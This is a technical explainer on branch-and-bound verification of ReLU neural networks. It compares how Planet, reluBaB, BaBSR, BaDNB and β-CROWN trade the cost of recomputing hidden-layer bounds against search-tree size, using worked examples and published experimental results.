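Search trees are rarely full, which makes recomputation less likely to save time. If the verifier can always prune one of the two children, each level adds only two subproblems, so a tree ten levels deep has 21. For recomputation to save time at a ratio of 400, the inheriting verifier would need more than 8,421 subproblems, in a tree over 4,200 levels deep. The example network has only 500 ReLUs to split, so its tree cannot be that deep. Cutting a few levels saves the most work in a wide tree, where many subproblems remain open at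 every depth.

### Why depth cuts both ways

The number of multiplications needed to recompute the hidden-layer bounds grows with the square of the network's depth, while the number for the output bound grows in proportion to depth. With ten hidden layers of width 100, the hidden-layer bounds take 90 million multiplications and the output bound takes 100,000. This ratio of 900 is up from 400 with five layers, but the threshold rises only from 8.6 to 9.8 levels of a full tree.

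Recomputing bounds takes more computation in deeper networks, but it can also tighten them more, because looseness accumulates from layer to layer. A split in the first hidden layer requires the most recomputation and can improve the bounds of the most layers. After a split in the last hidden layer, there are no later hidden-layer bounds to recompute.

In Müller and colleagues' tests on a six-layer classifier of handwritten digits with 500 neurons per layer, the program with interval bounds for the hidden neurons proved none of 9,844 images robust, with a median time of 0.13 milliseconds per image. The program with full back-substitution proved 7,291, with a median time of 9.06 milliseconds. It took about 70 times as long, although the operation count implies a factor of a few hundred. Parallel hardware and skipped neurons explain only part of that gap, because the two programs differ in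 other ways too.

On a larger network trained with a method based on interval bounds, the extra work raised the count only from 9,332 images to 9,338, so depth alone does not reliably predict the benefit. Both experiments also measured the gain over interval bounds at the root. A child inherits bounds that back-substitution has already tightened, so recomputing them after one split will usually gain much less than the first experiment suggests.

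### Partial policies

A verifier can also recompute some of the bounds and inherit the rest. Bunel and colleagues note that updating only some layers is sometimes enough, and that the gain is not proportional to the number of bounds updated. Some layers also take more computation than others. After a split in the first hidden layer of the example network, recomputing the second layer takes 2 million multiplications and the fifth takes 8 million. Updating only the second layer lowers the ratio from 400 to 40. This tightens the triangles in that layer, but the later layers keep their old bounds and triangles.

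Another option is to shorten the backward pass. Lyu and colleagues stop it after a fixed number of layers and substitute linear bounds, already derived in terms of the input, for the neurons there. If the pass goes back only one layer, each hidden layer needs one matrix product per side instead of up to four. The example then takes 8 million multiplications instead of 20 million, and the number grows linearly with depth instead of quadratically.

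Using stored limits saves computation but gives somewhat looser bounds. For example, when two neurons depend on the same earlier ReLU and a later neuron takes their difference, full back-substitution can cancel the shared part before relaxing that ReLU. The stored limits were computed by relaxing it separately for each neuron, possibly with different lines, and the difference between those lines remains in the bound.

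*BaB-ND* (2024), which uses branch-and-bound to plan a robot's movements, also stops the backward pass early, but it takes the ranges at the stopping points from sampled values. This avoids computing hidden-layer bounds recursively. A verifier could not use such ranges in a proof, because sampling can miss the extreme values.

According to *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022), many verifiers already bound the hidden neurons with a method that takes less computation than the one they use for the output. Interval propagation takes the least. Updating the last four layers of the example this way takes 80,000 multiplications, 1.6 times as many as the output bound, so it is worthwhile if it saves at least 1.4 levels of branching. However, interval bounds are often looser than the inherited ones, in which case the verifier keeps the inherited bounds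 and the update doesn't help.

A verifier can also recompute bounds for only selected neurons. Zhou and colleagues rank the unstable neurons by BaBSR's branching score and tighten the bounds of only the highest-ranked ones. The other neurons' bounds can still improve a little, because the split constraints also shrink the input box that all neurons share. With full back-substitution, recomputing ten neurons per layer in the example would take a tenth of the computation needed for all of them. Zhou and colleagues save more time by reusing stored linear limits, which in one of their examples takes 0.3 seconds per subproblem instead of 10.

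The verifier can also decide whether to recompute for each subproblem separately. It can first compute the output bound with the inherited hidden-layer bounds, and recompute them only if that output bound fails to prune the subproblem. This avoids recomputation where the inherited bounds suffice, but requires one additional output bound for every other subproblem.

Recomputing only near the root limits the extra compute in large trees, and every descendant inherits the tighter bounds. The first three levels below the root contain at most 14 subproblems. If recomputing the hidden-layer bounds takes 400 times as much compute as one output bound, doing so in all 14 takes as much as 5,600 output bounds. If the whole search would otherwise take 100,000 subproblems, recomputation saves compute overall once it removes more than 5.6% of them. However, few phases are fixed this early, so there may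 be little to tighten.

Deeper in the tree, each further split tends to raise the output bound by less. De Palma and colleagues use this to decide how many optimisation steps to spend on the output bound. They track the average improvement from parent to child and estimate, on a test subproblem, how much a larger number of steps would add. They switch to the larger number when

average improvement from a split < (improvement from extra steps) × (old cost)/(new cost).

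A verifier could apply the same test to hidden-layer bounds, but the test would be very strict when recomputing them takes far more work than the rest of the subproblem. If it takes 400 times as much, the total work per subproblem rises by a factor of 401, so recomputation would have to raise the output bound by 401 times as much as an average split. In a full tree where every split gives the same improvement, 8.6 times as much would be enough, because each level the verifier avoids halves the number of subproblems.

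## Planet, reluBaB and BaBSR: refreshing the bounds after every split

Only experiments can show how many subproblems recomputation removes in practice. In *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) ran the first direct test by comparing Ehlers's verifier Planet, which computes its hidden-layer bounds once, with their reluBaB, which recomputes all of them in every subproblem. reluBaB did much better than Planet on a deep network but worse on a shallow one. An extended version of the paper in 2020 added larger networks, on which reluBaB solved nothing. It also introduced BaBSR, a verifier that updates the bounds with faster methods.

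### Planet keeps its root bounds

Ehlers built Planet from a Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solver, which chooses ReLU phases, and a linear-programming solver, which checks them. Planet tightens its hidden-layer bounds with linear programs only before the search starts. These programs include the conditions a counterexample must meet, such as f ≤ 0, so the bounds need to cover only inputs that could be counterexamples. Planet repeats the tightening until the total change falls below 1.0 or it has made 5,000 updates, with at least three for every neuron.

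After each decision in the search, Planet passes interval bounds forward and backward through the network to see whether the phases fixed so far determine any others. For example, if a neuron must receive a positive value from one of two ReLUs and the first is inactive, the second must be active. This step takes time proportional to the size of the network. Planet then tests the fixed phases with a linear program.

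The triangles in this linear program keep their root values of l and u. The interval step can remove a triangle by fixing a phase, but Planet never shrinks one. In the worked network, Planet would detect that a ≤ 0 makes c inactive, as recomputation does. If a split only narrowed the range of c from [−2, 2] to [−2, 1], c would stay unstable and Planet would keep the wider triangle.

### reluBaB rebuilds every triangle

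reluBaB uses the same triangle relaxation but rebuilds it in each subproblem. Working forward one layer at a time, it minimises and maximises each neuron's input with linear programs that include the split constraints, and uses the results to build that layer's triangles. One more linear program gives the output bound. It also evaluates the network at random points in search of a counterexample, and it always continues with the open subproblem that has the lowest output bound.

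The first comparison used the vehicle-collision and aircraft networks from the experiment on shrinking input regions. The vehicle network has six inputs, a layer of 40 units followed by max-pooling (which passes on the largest value in each group), and a layer of 19 units. Its 500 properties concern how far an input can change before the prediction changes, and some are very close to the boundary between true and false. The aircraft network, ACAS, has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons and 188 properties. Each verifier had two hours per property, 20 gigabytes of memory and one processor core.

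On the vehicle network, most verifiers solved every property within about ten seconds, and Planet was among the fastest. reluBaB was much slower than the rest. The network has so few layers that its bounds accumulate little looseness for reluBaB to remove.

The best existing tool on ACAS was Reluplex, a verifier based on the simplex algorithm for linear programming. It solved 149 of the 188 properties (79.26%), so Planet solved at most that many. Bunel and colleagues plot the share of properties that Planet and reluBaB solved over time, and describe reluBaB's lead as significant. reluBaB performed similarly to BaB, which also rebuilds every bound but splits the input box. BaBSB, a version of BaB that chooses more carefully which input to split, solved 185 properties (98.40%) within one hour.

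The verifiers that rebuild their bounds spent far longer on each subproblem:

| Verifier | What it splits | When it computes hidden-layer bounds by linear programming | Average time per subproblem |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaB | Input box | Every subproblem | 2.11 s |
| BaBSB | Input box | Every subproblem | 1.81 s |
| reluBaB | ReLUs | Every subproblem | 1.69 s |
| Planet | ReLUs | Once, before the search | 0.0015 s |

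ACAS has 300 hidden neurons, so rebuilding the bounds can take 600 linear programs, two per neuron, plus one for the output. At 1.69 seconds per subproblem, reluBaB spent an average of less than 3 milliseconds on each program. If every program took equally long, reusing the parent's bounds would make each subproblem about 600 times faster. Rebuilding would then save time overall only if it made a full tree more than about 9.2 levels shallower.

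At their average speeds, Planet could examine 4.8 million subproblems in two hours, more than 1,100 times as many as reluBaB, which could examine about 4,300. reluBaB still solved more properties in the same time, so it must have needed far smaller trees on many of them. On a subset of 20 ACAS properties, the verifiers that rebuild their bounds did need significantly fewer subproblems than Planet and Reluplex. The choice of split mattered too, since BaBSB needed only about a tenth as many subproblems as BaB.

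### Other differences between Planet and reluBaB

Bunel and colleagues say reluBaB outperforms Planet because it recomputes the bounds after every split, since the two verifiers use the same branching strategy and relaxation. But the verifiers also differ in other ways that affect the result.

The most important difference between Planet and reluBaB is that Planet reports a counterexample only after it has fixed the phase of every neuron, whereas reluBaB can find one by chance at a random point. Planet solved none of the false ACAS properties, while the new methods solved most of them very quickly. Random sampling alone could explain this part of the gap, so only the true properties give a fair test of rebuilding the bounds.

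Planet and reluBaB both split ReLUs, but reluBaB follows the order of the layers, while Planet leaves the choice to the SAT solver. For the network in the worked example, changing the order of the splits reduced the number of subproblems more than recomputing the bounds did.

Planet is written in C++ and uses the free solver GLPK, while reluBaB is written in Python and uses the commercial solver Gurobi. In the 2020 version, Bunel and colleagues ask readers to take into account that Gurobi may be faster.

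Some differences favour Planet. When a combination of phases proves impossible, Planet looks for a small group of phases that contradict each other and excludes every subproblem containing that group. reluBaB has no such mechanism. Planet also uses the conditions for a counterexample to tighten its root bounds. On true properties, the comparison might therefore understate the value of rebuilding.

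Neither version of the paper includes the cleaner experiment of turning off the rebuilding in reluBaB and changing nothing else. The closest comparison uses MIPplanet, which gives Gurobi the whole problem with a 0-or-1 variable for the phase of each ReLU. On ACAS, Gurobi was much slower with interval bounds for the hidden neurons than with bounds from linear programs. The solver and the encoding were the same, so the bounds explain the difference. However, both runs used bounds computed before Gurobi's search began, so the experiment is evidence for tight bounds at the root but not for recomputing them after each split.

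### Where full rebuilding becomes too slow

The 2020 version adds two convolutional networks that classify handwritten digits, both trained to resist attack. The larger has 4,804 hidden neurons and the smaller 1,226. For each property, the verifier must determine whether the predicted digit can change if each pixel changes by up to ε. The values of ε range from 0.14 to 0.175 for the larger network and from 0.11 to 0.14 for the smaller. There are 1,000 properties for the larger network and 1,200 for the smaller, with a time limit of one hour per property.

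Bunel and colleagues ran a preliminary test on properties that MIPplanet could solve within 100 seconds. With the same limit, reluBaB, Planet and Reluplex solved none of them.

A rough calculation shows why reluBaB failed. Solving one linear program for the output of the smaller network takes 0.17 seconds, so solving two for each of the 1,226 neurons would take about seven minutes if each took that long. The programs for early layers are smaller, but even in half the time reluBaB could not have finished the root within 100 seconds. On the larger network, one linear program takes more than 2 seconds, so a single subproblem could take five hours.

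Planet may not have failed because it inherits its bounds during the search. It also tightens its root bounds with linear programs for every neuron, and it may have run out of time before its first split.

In 2017, the new verifiers recomputed every bound in every subproblem. The 2020 version recommends deciding case by case whether to recompute all, some or none of the bounds, depending on the network's size, the number of inputs, and the magnitude and correlation of the weights.

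### BaBSR's refresh rule

BaBSR recomputes hidden-layer bounds after every split but uses no linear programs for them. It proceeds as follows:

1. Set the upper or lower bound of the split neuron to 0, depending on the child.
2. For each later layer, compute bounds by interval propagation and by a method from Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, and keep the better ones.
3. Build the triangles from these bounds and solve one linear program for the output, including the split constraints.
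4. Evaluate the network at the solution of the linear program, in case it is a counterexample.

Wong and Kolter's method is a form of back-substitution that gives the lower limit of an unstable ReLU the same slope as the upper side of its triangle:

uz/(u − l) ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Because the two lines are parallel, the backward pass multiplies a ReLU's coefficient by u/(u − l) whether that coefficient is positive or negative. The upper and lower bounds on a neuron therefore have the same linear terms and differ only in their constants, so one pass can produce both.

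Neither Wong and Kolter's method nor interval propagation always gives better bounds. In the worked network's child with a ≤ 0, c = −ReLU(b) and b lies between −2 and 2. Wong and Kolter's lower limit, ReLU(b) ≥ b/2, gives c ≤ −b/2, which can reach 1, so c would stay unstable. Interval propagation uses ReLU(b) ≥ 0, which gives c ≤ 0, so c is inactive.

The toy network gives the opposite result. If a later neuron receives ReLU(a) + ReLU(b), interval propagation gives an upper bound of 8, while Wong and Kolter's method gives 4 because the two variables cancel.

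Only the linear program for the output fully enforces the split constraint, and its triangles may be wider than reluBaB's. Bunel and colleagues accept that BaBSR may therefore need many more branches, and report that the tradeoff is often worthwhile.

On the smaller digit network, BaBSR clearly outperformed MIPplanet on easy properties, but MIPplanet was slightly ahead on the hardest ones. On the larger network, BaBSR was well ahead throughout. The paper attributes these gains to BaBSR's choice of ReLUs and its early discovery of counterexamples, not to its refreshed bounds. The results show that BaBSR can perform well while refreshing its bounds after every split, but not how much the refresh helped.

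### Tightening one layer with linear programs

A variant called BaBSRL tests partial updating more directly. It uses linear programs for the layer directly before the split ReLU and BaBSR's quick methods for the rest. Because that layer contains the values entering the split ReLU and its neighbours, BaBSRL can find effects of the split within the layer that BaBSR's refresh misses.

The test networks, called TwinStream, make these effects unusually strong. Each consists of two halves with identical weights and inputs, so every neuron in one half has a twin in the other that always takes the same value. The last layer subtracts one half's output from the other's and adds a positive margin, so the network's output always equals the margin and the property is always true. The 81 networks have 5 to 25 inputs, two to five layers, and 5 to 25 neurons per layer in each half.

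For example, suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons with input values z = x and z′ = x, and output ReLU(z) − ReLU(z′) + 0.1. If the verifier splits z, the child with z ≤ 0 also has z′ ≤ 0, so its output is 0.1. BaBSR's refresh leaves the bounds of z′ at −1 and 1, because z′ is in the same layer as z. The triangle relaxation built from these old bounds allows ReLU(z′) to reach 1/2 when x = 0, so the lower bound on the output is −0.4. A linear program for z′ that includes z ≤ 0 reduces the upper bound of z′ to 0, which raises the lower bound on the output to 0.1. The lower bound for the child with z ≥ 0 improves by the same amount.

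Splitting z′ first would also solve this example, and BaBSR would choose that split based on its score. The score is less reliable in TwinStream networks with more neurons because it estimates a split's effect as if the other neurons stayed the same. Tighter bounds shrink the triangles and make later scores more accurate.

BaBSRL performed better than BaBSR and reluBaB on these networks. With four hidden layers of 25 neurons in each half, computing hidden-layer bounds can take reluBaB 400 linear programs per subproblem, while BaBSRL needs 100 and BaBSR needs none. Updating one layer tightly thus worked better than updating all layers or none, which supports the paper's finding that the gain is not proportional to the number of bounds updated.

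The comparison between BaBSR and BaBSRL is also better controlled than the one between Planet and reluBaB, because BaBSR and BaBSRL differ only in how they bound one layer. BaBSR's lead over reluBaB is harder to interpret because reluBaB also chooses its splits differently. MIPplanet outperformed all the branch-and-bound verifiers on the TwinStream networks. These networks have random weights, and Bunel and colleagues caution that they may not represent real uses.

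### Why the quick refresh is nearly free

BaBSR solves a linear program for the output of every subproblem. Lu and Kumar ran BaBSR on networks that classify small colour photographs and found that these linear programs took most of its time. Each branch took roughly one second on their smallest network and ten on their deepest.

The larger digit network has hidden layers of 3,136, 1,568 and 100 neurons, so after a split in the first layer, BaBSR needs new bounds for the 1,668 neurons in the second and third. If one backward pass gives both bounds of a neuron, Wong and Kolter's method needs at most about 125 million multiplications for the whole refresh, and interval propagation adds very little. A processor core doing a billion multiplications per second, a modest rate, would take about an eighth of a second.

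The linear program for the output takes more than 2 seconds, so the refresh adds about 6% to the time per subproblem. Refreshing is worthwhile if inheriting the bounds would require more than about 6% more subproblems. If BaBSR also used linear programs for the hidden neurons, and each took as long as the one for the output, it would need 3,336 of them per subproblem. The number of subproblems would then have to fall by a factor of more than 3,300 to make up for the added time.

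BaBSR's choice of splits reduces the work further. It avoids splitting neurons in the layer with the sparsest connections until the scores in the other layers become small. In this network, the sparsest layer is the first, where a split affects the most later neurons. After a split in the second layer, only the 100 neurons in the third layer need new bounds, and the refresh takes about 45 million multiplications.

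Refreshing the hidden-layer bounds adds little to the running time only because the linear program that bounds the output is so slow. A single backward pass for the output of the same network takes about 0.6 million multiplications. If the verifier used that pass instead, the refresh after a first-layer split would take about 200 times as much work as bounding the output. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* gives faster output bounds as the reason its verifier, BaDNB, stops refreshing the hidden-layer bounds after the root.

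## BaDNB: hidden-layer bounds computed once, at the root

BaDNB (Branch and Dual Network Bound) computes the hidden-layer bounds only at the root, and every descendant inherits them, whereas BaBSR refreshes them after every split. De Palma and colleagues kept BaBSR's overall design but replaced its linear program for the output with a much faster solver. They stopped refreshing the hidden-layer bounds because even a quick refresh then took a large part of the time spent on each subproblem. In tests, computing the bounds once saved time on all three networks, although the searches went through more subproblems.

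### A faster output bound

BaBSR's linear program links all the layers of the network, which makes it slow to solve. De Palma and colleagues divide it into one small problem per layer. Neighbouring problems each get their own copy of the values that pass between them, and the difference between the two copies of each value is multiplied by a multiplier and added to the objective. Every choice of multipliers gives a valid lower bound on f, and the best choice gives the same bound as the linear program. Once the multipliers are fixed, each small problem is easy to solve. For an unstable ReLU, the minimum lies at one of the three corners of its triangle, (l, 0), (0, 0) or (u, u), so the solver only compares three numbers.

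Their solver, Proximal, improves the multipliers over about 100 iterations, and each child subproblem starts from its parent's multipliers. It runs on a GPU and handles 200 to 300 subproblems at once. On the smallest test network, BaBSR averaged 193 milliseconds per subproblem with Gurobi and 4.9 with Proximal.

De Palma and colleagues also tried bounding the output with a single backward pass. This reduced the time per subproblem only to 3.3 milliseconds, because BaBSR still recomputed its hidden-layer bounds. The looser output bounds also raised the share of properties that timed out from 20% to 66%. Reducing the work on the hidden layers therefore looked more promising than making the output bound even faster.

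### The root-only rule

BaDNB bounds every hidden neuron at the root with both CROWN and Wong and Kolter's method and keeps the better result. The two methods use different lower limits for an unstable ReLU, and either can be tighter. For a neuron with bounds of −3 and 1, CROWN uses 0 as the lower limit, while Wong and Kolter use z/4, which can be as low as −0.75. For bounds of −2 and 2, CROWN uses z, which can be as low as −2, while Wong and Kolter use z/2, which can only be as low as −1.

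CROWN replaces the interval propagation that BaBSR uses in its refresh. It usually gives much tighter bounds, although interval propagation does better in the worked network's child with a ≤ 0. Proximal could tighten the hidden-layer bounds further, but De Palma and colleagues found that solvers of this kind take about a thousand times as long as CROWN.

After a split, Proximal restricts the chosen neuron's value to the range its new phase allows, so the output bound accounts for the split constraint. All other unstable neurons keep their triangles from the root.

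BaDNB also chooses its splits differently from BaBSR. It uses quick scores to pick up to two candidates in each layer, then computes a fast output bound for both children of each candidate. It selects the split whose weaker child has the highest bound. During the search, BaDNB increases the number of Proximal iterations based on the test described earlier, which compares the gain from extra iterations with the gain from another split.

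### The OVAL networks

The main tests use three convolutional networks that classify small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Lu and Kumar trained these networks to resist attack with Wong and Kolter's method. De Palma and colleagues call this set of networks and properties OVAL.

| Network | Neurons in each hidden layer | Total ReLUs | New bounds after a first-layer split |
|---|---|---|---|
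| Base | 2,048; 1,024; 100 | 3,172 | 2,248 |
| Wide | 4,096; 2,048; 100 | 6,244 | 4,296 |
| Deep | 2,048; 2,048; 2,048; 512; 100 | 6,756 | 9,416 |

The last column counts a lower and an upper bound for every neuron in the later layers. After a split in the second layer, Base and Wide need only 200 new bounds, while Deep still needs 5,320.

Each network has 100 properties. Each property states that the correct class keeps a higher score than one randomly chosen rival when every pixel can change by up to ε. Lu and Kumar set ε separately for each image by binary search with BaBSR, keeping only properties that BaBSR proved or timed out on. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (2021), which uses properties from the same dataset, reports that the networks are robust on all of them. No verifier can therefore finish early by finding a counterexample, which was a problem in the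 comparison between Planet and reluBaB.

### The ablation

De Palma and colleagues compared three ways of bounding the hidden neurons, each time using Proximal to bound the output and BaDNB's branching rule. Each property had a one-hour time limit, and timeouts count as one hour in the averages.

| Network | Hidden-layer bounds | Average time | Average subproblems | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
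| Base | Intervals and Wong–Kolter, every split | 526.77 s | 94,959 | 11% |
| Base | CROWN and Wong–Kolter, every split | 384.60 s | 56,824 | 7% |
| Base | CROWN and Wong–Kolter, root only | 329.46 s | 97,219 | 7% |
| Wide | Intervals and Wong–Kolter, every split | 245.67 s | 21,429 | 6% |
| Wide | CROWN and Wong–Kolter, every split | 248.23 s | 15,750 | 6% |
| Wide | CROWN and Wong–Kolter, root only | 230.30 s | 43,953 | 6% |
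| Deep | Intervals and Wong–Kolter, every split | 31.46 s | 1,704 | 0% |
| Deep | CROWN and Wong–Kolter, every split | 17.95 s | 490 | 0% |
| Deep | CROWN and Wong–Kolter, root only | 11.41 s | 534 | 0% |

For each network, the difference between the first two rows comes from the change of method. Using CROWN cut the number of subproblems by 40% on Base, 27% on Wide and 71% on Deep. The average time fell by 27% on Base and 43% on Deep but rose by 1% on Wide. De Palma and colleagues, however, write that it fell on all three.

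The difference between the last two rows comes from how often the hidden-layer bounds are computed. Computing them only at the root and letting the subproblems inherit them cut the average time on every OVAL network, by 14% on Base, 7% on Wide and 36% on Deep. The number of timeouts stayed the same, so the faster method did not solve more properties.

On Base and Deep, the better bounding method saved more time than computing the hidden-layer bounds only once did. The bounding method accounts for 142 of the 197 seconds saved on Base and 13.5 of the 20 seconds saved on Deep. On Wide, the whole saving came from computing the hidden-layer bounds only once.

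With CROWN, refreshing the hidden-layer bounds after every split made each subproblem take 2.0 times as long on Base, 3.0 times on Wide and 1.7 times on Deep, calculated as average time divided by average number of subproblems. It reduced the number of subproblems by factors of only 1.7, 2.8 and 1.1, so average total time increased on all three. The increases in time per subproblem are far below the factor of 401 in the earlier example, largely because Proximal makes many passes through the network for each output bound.

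The refresh added between 3 and 15 milliseconds per subproblem. BaBSR with Gurobi took 193 milliseconds per subproblem on Base, 452 on Wide and 923 on Deep, so the same refresh would have added only about 2% to that time. Refreshing could therefore make sense in BaBSR but not in BaDNB.

### How timeouts affect the averages

The one-hour limit hides much of the speedup from inheriting bounds. On Wide, six properties timed out both with and without refreshing, which adds 216 seconds to each average. Without those six, the average is 34 seconds with refreshing and 15 seconds with inherited bounds. On Base, the corresponding averages are 143 and 83 seconds. On the properties it solved, the version with inherited bounds therefore took 56% less time on Wide and 42% less on Base.

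The time limit also exaggerates the increase in subproblems. A verifier that spends less time on each subproblem gets through more of them before it times out, even if its bounds are just as tight. De Palma and colleagues attribute the higher counts to both this effect and the looser bounds. If subproblems took equally long on solved and unsolved properties, inheriting bounds increased the number needed for the solved ones by only about 17% on Base and a third on Wide. Deep had no timeouts, so the limit did not affect its 9% increase.

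Spending more computation on the output bound worked better than refreshing the hidden-layer bounds. On Deep, the complete BaDNB, which adjusts the number of Proximal iterations, needed 368 subproblems and 10.5 seconds. The version that refreshed with CROWN but kept the number of iterations fixed needed 490 subproblems and 18 seconds. On Wide, adjusting the iterations also reduced the timeouts from six to four. De Palma and colleagues did not test this adjustment together with refreshing, so combining the two might still help.

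### Larger networks trained with COLT

De Palma and colleagues also tested BaDNB on two larger CIFAR-10 networks trained with COLT, another method for making networks provably robust. They compared whole verifiers, so the results do not isolate the effect of refreshing hidden-layer bounds. The properties require the correct class to score higher than every other class, and ε is the value used in training, 2/255 for one network and 8/255 for the other. The time limit was again one hour.

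The 2/255 network has four hidden layers and about 49,400 ReLUs, and the 8/255 network has three and about 16,600. (The paper's table swaps these two totals, as the layer sizes show.) Refreshing the hidden-layer bounds after a first-layer split in the 2/255 network would require recomputing more than 33,000 bounds.

| Network | Properties | Verifier | Average time | Average subproblems | Timeouts |
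|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 82 | BaDNB | 211.06 s | 2,064 | 4.88% |
| 2/255 | 82 | BaBSR with Proximal | 842.00 s | 17,979 | 21.95% |
| 8/255 | 56 | BaDNB | 667.29 s | 17,255 | 14.29% |
| 8/255 | 56 | BaBSR with Proximal | 1,249.02 s | 55,653 | 33.93% |

BaDNB was much faster than BaBSR on both networks because it needed fewer subproblems. It spent longer on each one, about 102 milliseconds compared with 47 for BaBSR on the 2/255 network, and 39 compared with 22 on the 8/255 network. Inheriting bounds would not normally reduce the number of subproblems, so the likely causes are better splits, tighter root bounds from CROWN and more iterations on the output. A verifier that computes hidden-layer bounds only at the root can evidently perform well on networks of this size, but recomputing the bounds after splits might have improved it further.

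### How far the finding reaches

Refreshing can improve the bounds of only a few layers in the OVAL networks. Base and Wide have three hidden layers, so a first-layer split can tighten the bounds of two later layers, and a second-layer split can tighten only those of the last 100 neurons. Deep has five hidden layers, but refreshing still reduced its number of subproblems by only 8%. The ablation cannot show whether refreshing would be worthwhile in a much deeper network, where it could tighten more bounds but would also take more computation.

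The training method may also have reduced the benefit of refreshing. Wong and Kolter's method trains a network to be provably robust under their own bounds, so the bounds at the root are probably tighter than in an ordinary network and leave less room for improvement.

The choice of properties probably favoured refreshing, if anything. BaBSR refreshes its bounds, and Lu and Kumar used it to find values of ε that made the properties challenging but mostly solvable. The dataset may therefore leave out properties that only a verifier with inherited bounds could prove in time. But the selection also excludes many properties that require very large trees, where saving a few levels would matter most. The ablation provides little evidence about such properties, because the hardest ones timed out under both policies.

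Later tests no longer depend on BaBSR, but they still use networks of limited depth. The *Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) used the same three architectures in a benchmark called OVAL21, and based ε on a search for the largest change that a standard attack could not exploit. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) still uses these networks.

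The ablation is also limited because its refresh ignores the split constraints, as BaBSR's does. A refresh that enforced them might remove more subproblems, but it would take longer.

De Palma and colleagues expect that using their dual solver selectively on hidden-layer bounds would bring further improvements. A rule in *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* suggests how a verifier could decide where to use it. The rule chooses between two methods for the output bound by estimating the size of the tree below a subproblem. If the output bound is −L and each split raises it by i on average, a full tree would have about

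2^(L/i + 1) − 1

subproblems. For example, if L is 1 and i is 0.1, the tree has 2,047 subproblems. A tighter method that raises the starting bound by 0.2 reduces this to 511, so it is worthwhile if it takes less than four times as long per subproblem. Applied to refreshing on Wide, where the cost ratio was 3.0, the same reasoning would require a saving of about 1.6 levels. The code released by OVAL, the authors' research group at Oxford, can either reuse existing hidden-layer bounds or compute new ones layer by layer, so it already has the components for making this choice separately in different parts of the tree.

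## β-CROWN: split constraints in theory, inherited bounds in practice

BaDNB's output bound accounts for the split constraints, but computing it takes about 100 iterations of a purpose-built solver. Back-substitution is much faster but leaves the constraints out. Wang and colleagues' β-CROWN adds them to back-substitution with very little extra computation. In principle, it can also use them to tighten the hidden-layer bounds of every child. In the experiments, however, Wang and colleagues computed those bounds once, at the root, and the children inherited them.

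### Adding the constraints to the backward pass

For each hidden layer, β-CROWN records the child's splits in a diagonal matrix S with one diagonal entry per neuron. The entry is −1 if the neuron's input must be at least 0, +1 if it must be at most 0, and 0 if the verifier has not split the neuron. If z is the vector of inputs to the layer's ReLUs, every entry of Sz is at most 0 wherever the child's constraints hold.

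Each split neuron has a multiplier of at least 0, and β stands for the row of multipliers in one layer. The method bounds f as follows:

1. Replace the last layer's ReLUs by linear limits, as in CROWN. The split ReLUs are already linear and need no limit. The result is a linear expression in z that never exceeds f in the child.
2. Add βSz. This term is zero or negative throughout the child, so the new expression never exceeds f there either.
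3. Use the weights and biases to rewrite z in terms of the previous layer's ReLU outputs. Repeat steps 1 and 2 for that layer, with its own S and β, and continue back to the input.
4. Minimise the resulting linear function of x over the whole box.
5. Adjust the multipliers to raise this minimum, and repeat.

Any β of at least 0 gives a sound bound, though, as with α, a poor choice makes it loose. The final linear function is at or below f at every input in the child, and the box contains the child, so the linear function's minimum over the box is at most the minimum of f over the child.

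The same result follows from weak duality. Minimising an expression over the child is equivalent to minimising over the whole box if, at each input x, β is chosen to make the expression plus βSz as large as possible. If x violates a constraint, β can make the total arbitrarily large, so the minimum does not occur there. If x is in the child, β = 0 is the best choice and leaves the expression unchanged. β-CROWN instead chooses β first and then minimises over x. Choosing β without knowing x can never give a higher value than choosing it with x known, so the result is a valid lower bound.

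The reversal makes the minimisation easy. Once β is fixed, the function at the input has the form (v + Mβ)·x + m·β + k. Here v and k are the coefficients and constant from ordinary back-substitution, and M and m carry the split neurons' own expressions back to the input. For a box with centre x₀ and half-width ε, the verifier maximises

(v + Mβ)·x₀ − ε‖v + Mβ‖₁ + m·β + k

over β ≥ 0, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. This takes no linear-programming solver.

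Each pass needs one extra addition per split neuron, since all other entries of S are 0. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* derives the same objective from the linear program and also notes that only split neurons need a β. A child 12 splits below the root therefore has 12 multipliers for its output bound, however large the network is.

### β in the worked network

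In the child of the example network where a ≥ 0, the inherited bounds for c give f ≥ a/2 + ReLU(b)/2 − 0.5. The verifier replaces ReLU(b) with its lower limit, 0, and ignoring the constraint a ≥ 0 then lowers the output bound to −1.5.

The entry of S for this neuron is −1, so β-CROWN adds −βa:

f ≥ (0.5 − β)a − 0.5.

With β = 0.5, a cancels and the output bound rises from −1.5 to −0.5. Other values give weaker but still correct bounds: −1 for β = 0.25, −1.5 for β = 1 and −3.5 for β = 2.

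Gradient steps find the right value of β because the minimising input determines which way to move. While β is below 0.5, that input has a = −2 and violates the constraint, so increasing β raises the bound. Above 0.5, the minimum moves to x₁ = x₂ = 1, where a = 2 strictly satisfies the constraint, so increasing β lowers the bound. Wang and colleagues take 20 steps with Adam, a standard gradient method, using a step size for β that starts at 0.05 and shrinks by 2% each step. Starting from β = 0, eleven such steps would bring β to about 0.498 and the output bound to about −0.504.

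This calculation used slope 0 for the neuron with input b. For a general slope α, the output bound is

−0.5 − max(|1 − 2β|, α).

Without β, the bound is −1.5 for any slope. With slope 1, which CROWN's rule would choose here, the bound is −1.5 for every β from 0 to 1. The verifier has to adjust both the slope and β to reach −0.5.

Even −0.5 is too low to prune the child, because the triangle for c remains.

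### The same limit as the linear program

Wang and colleagues prove that, for fixed hidden-layer bounds, the best α and β give the same output bound as a linear program with the triangle relaxations and the split constraints. In the child above, both bounds are −0.5.

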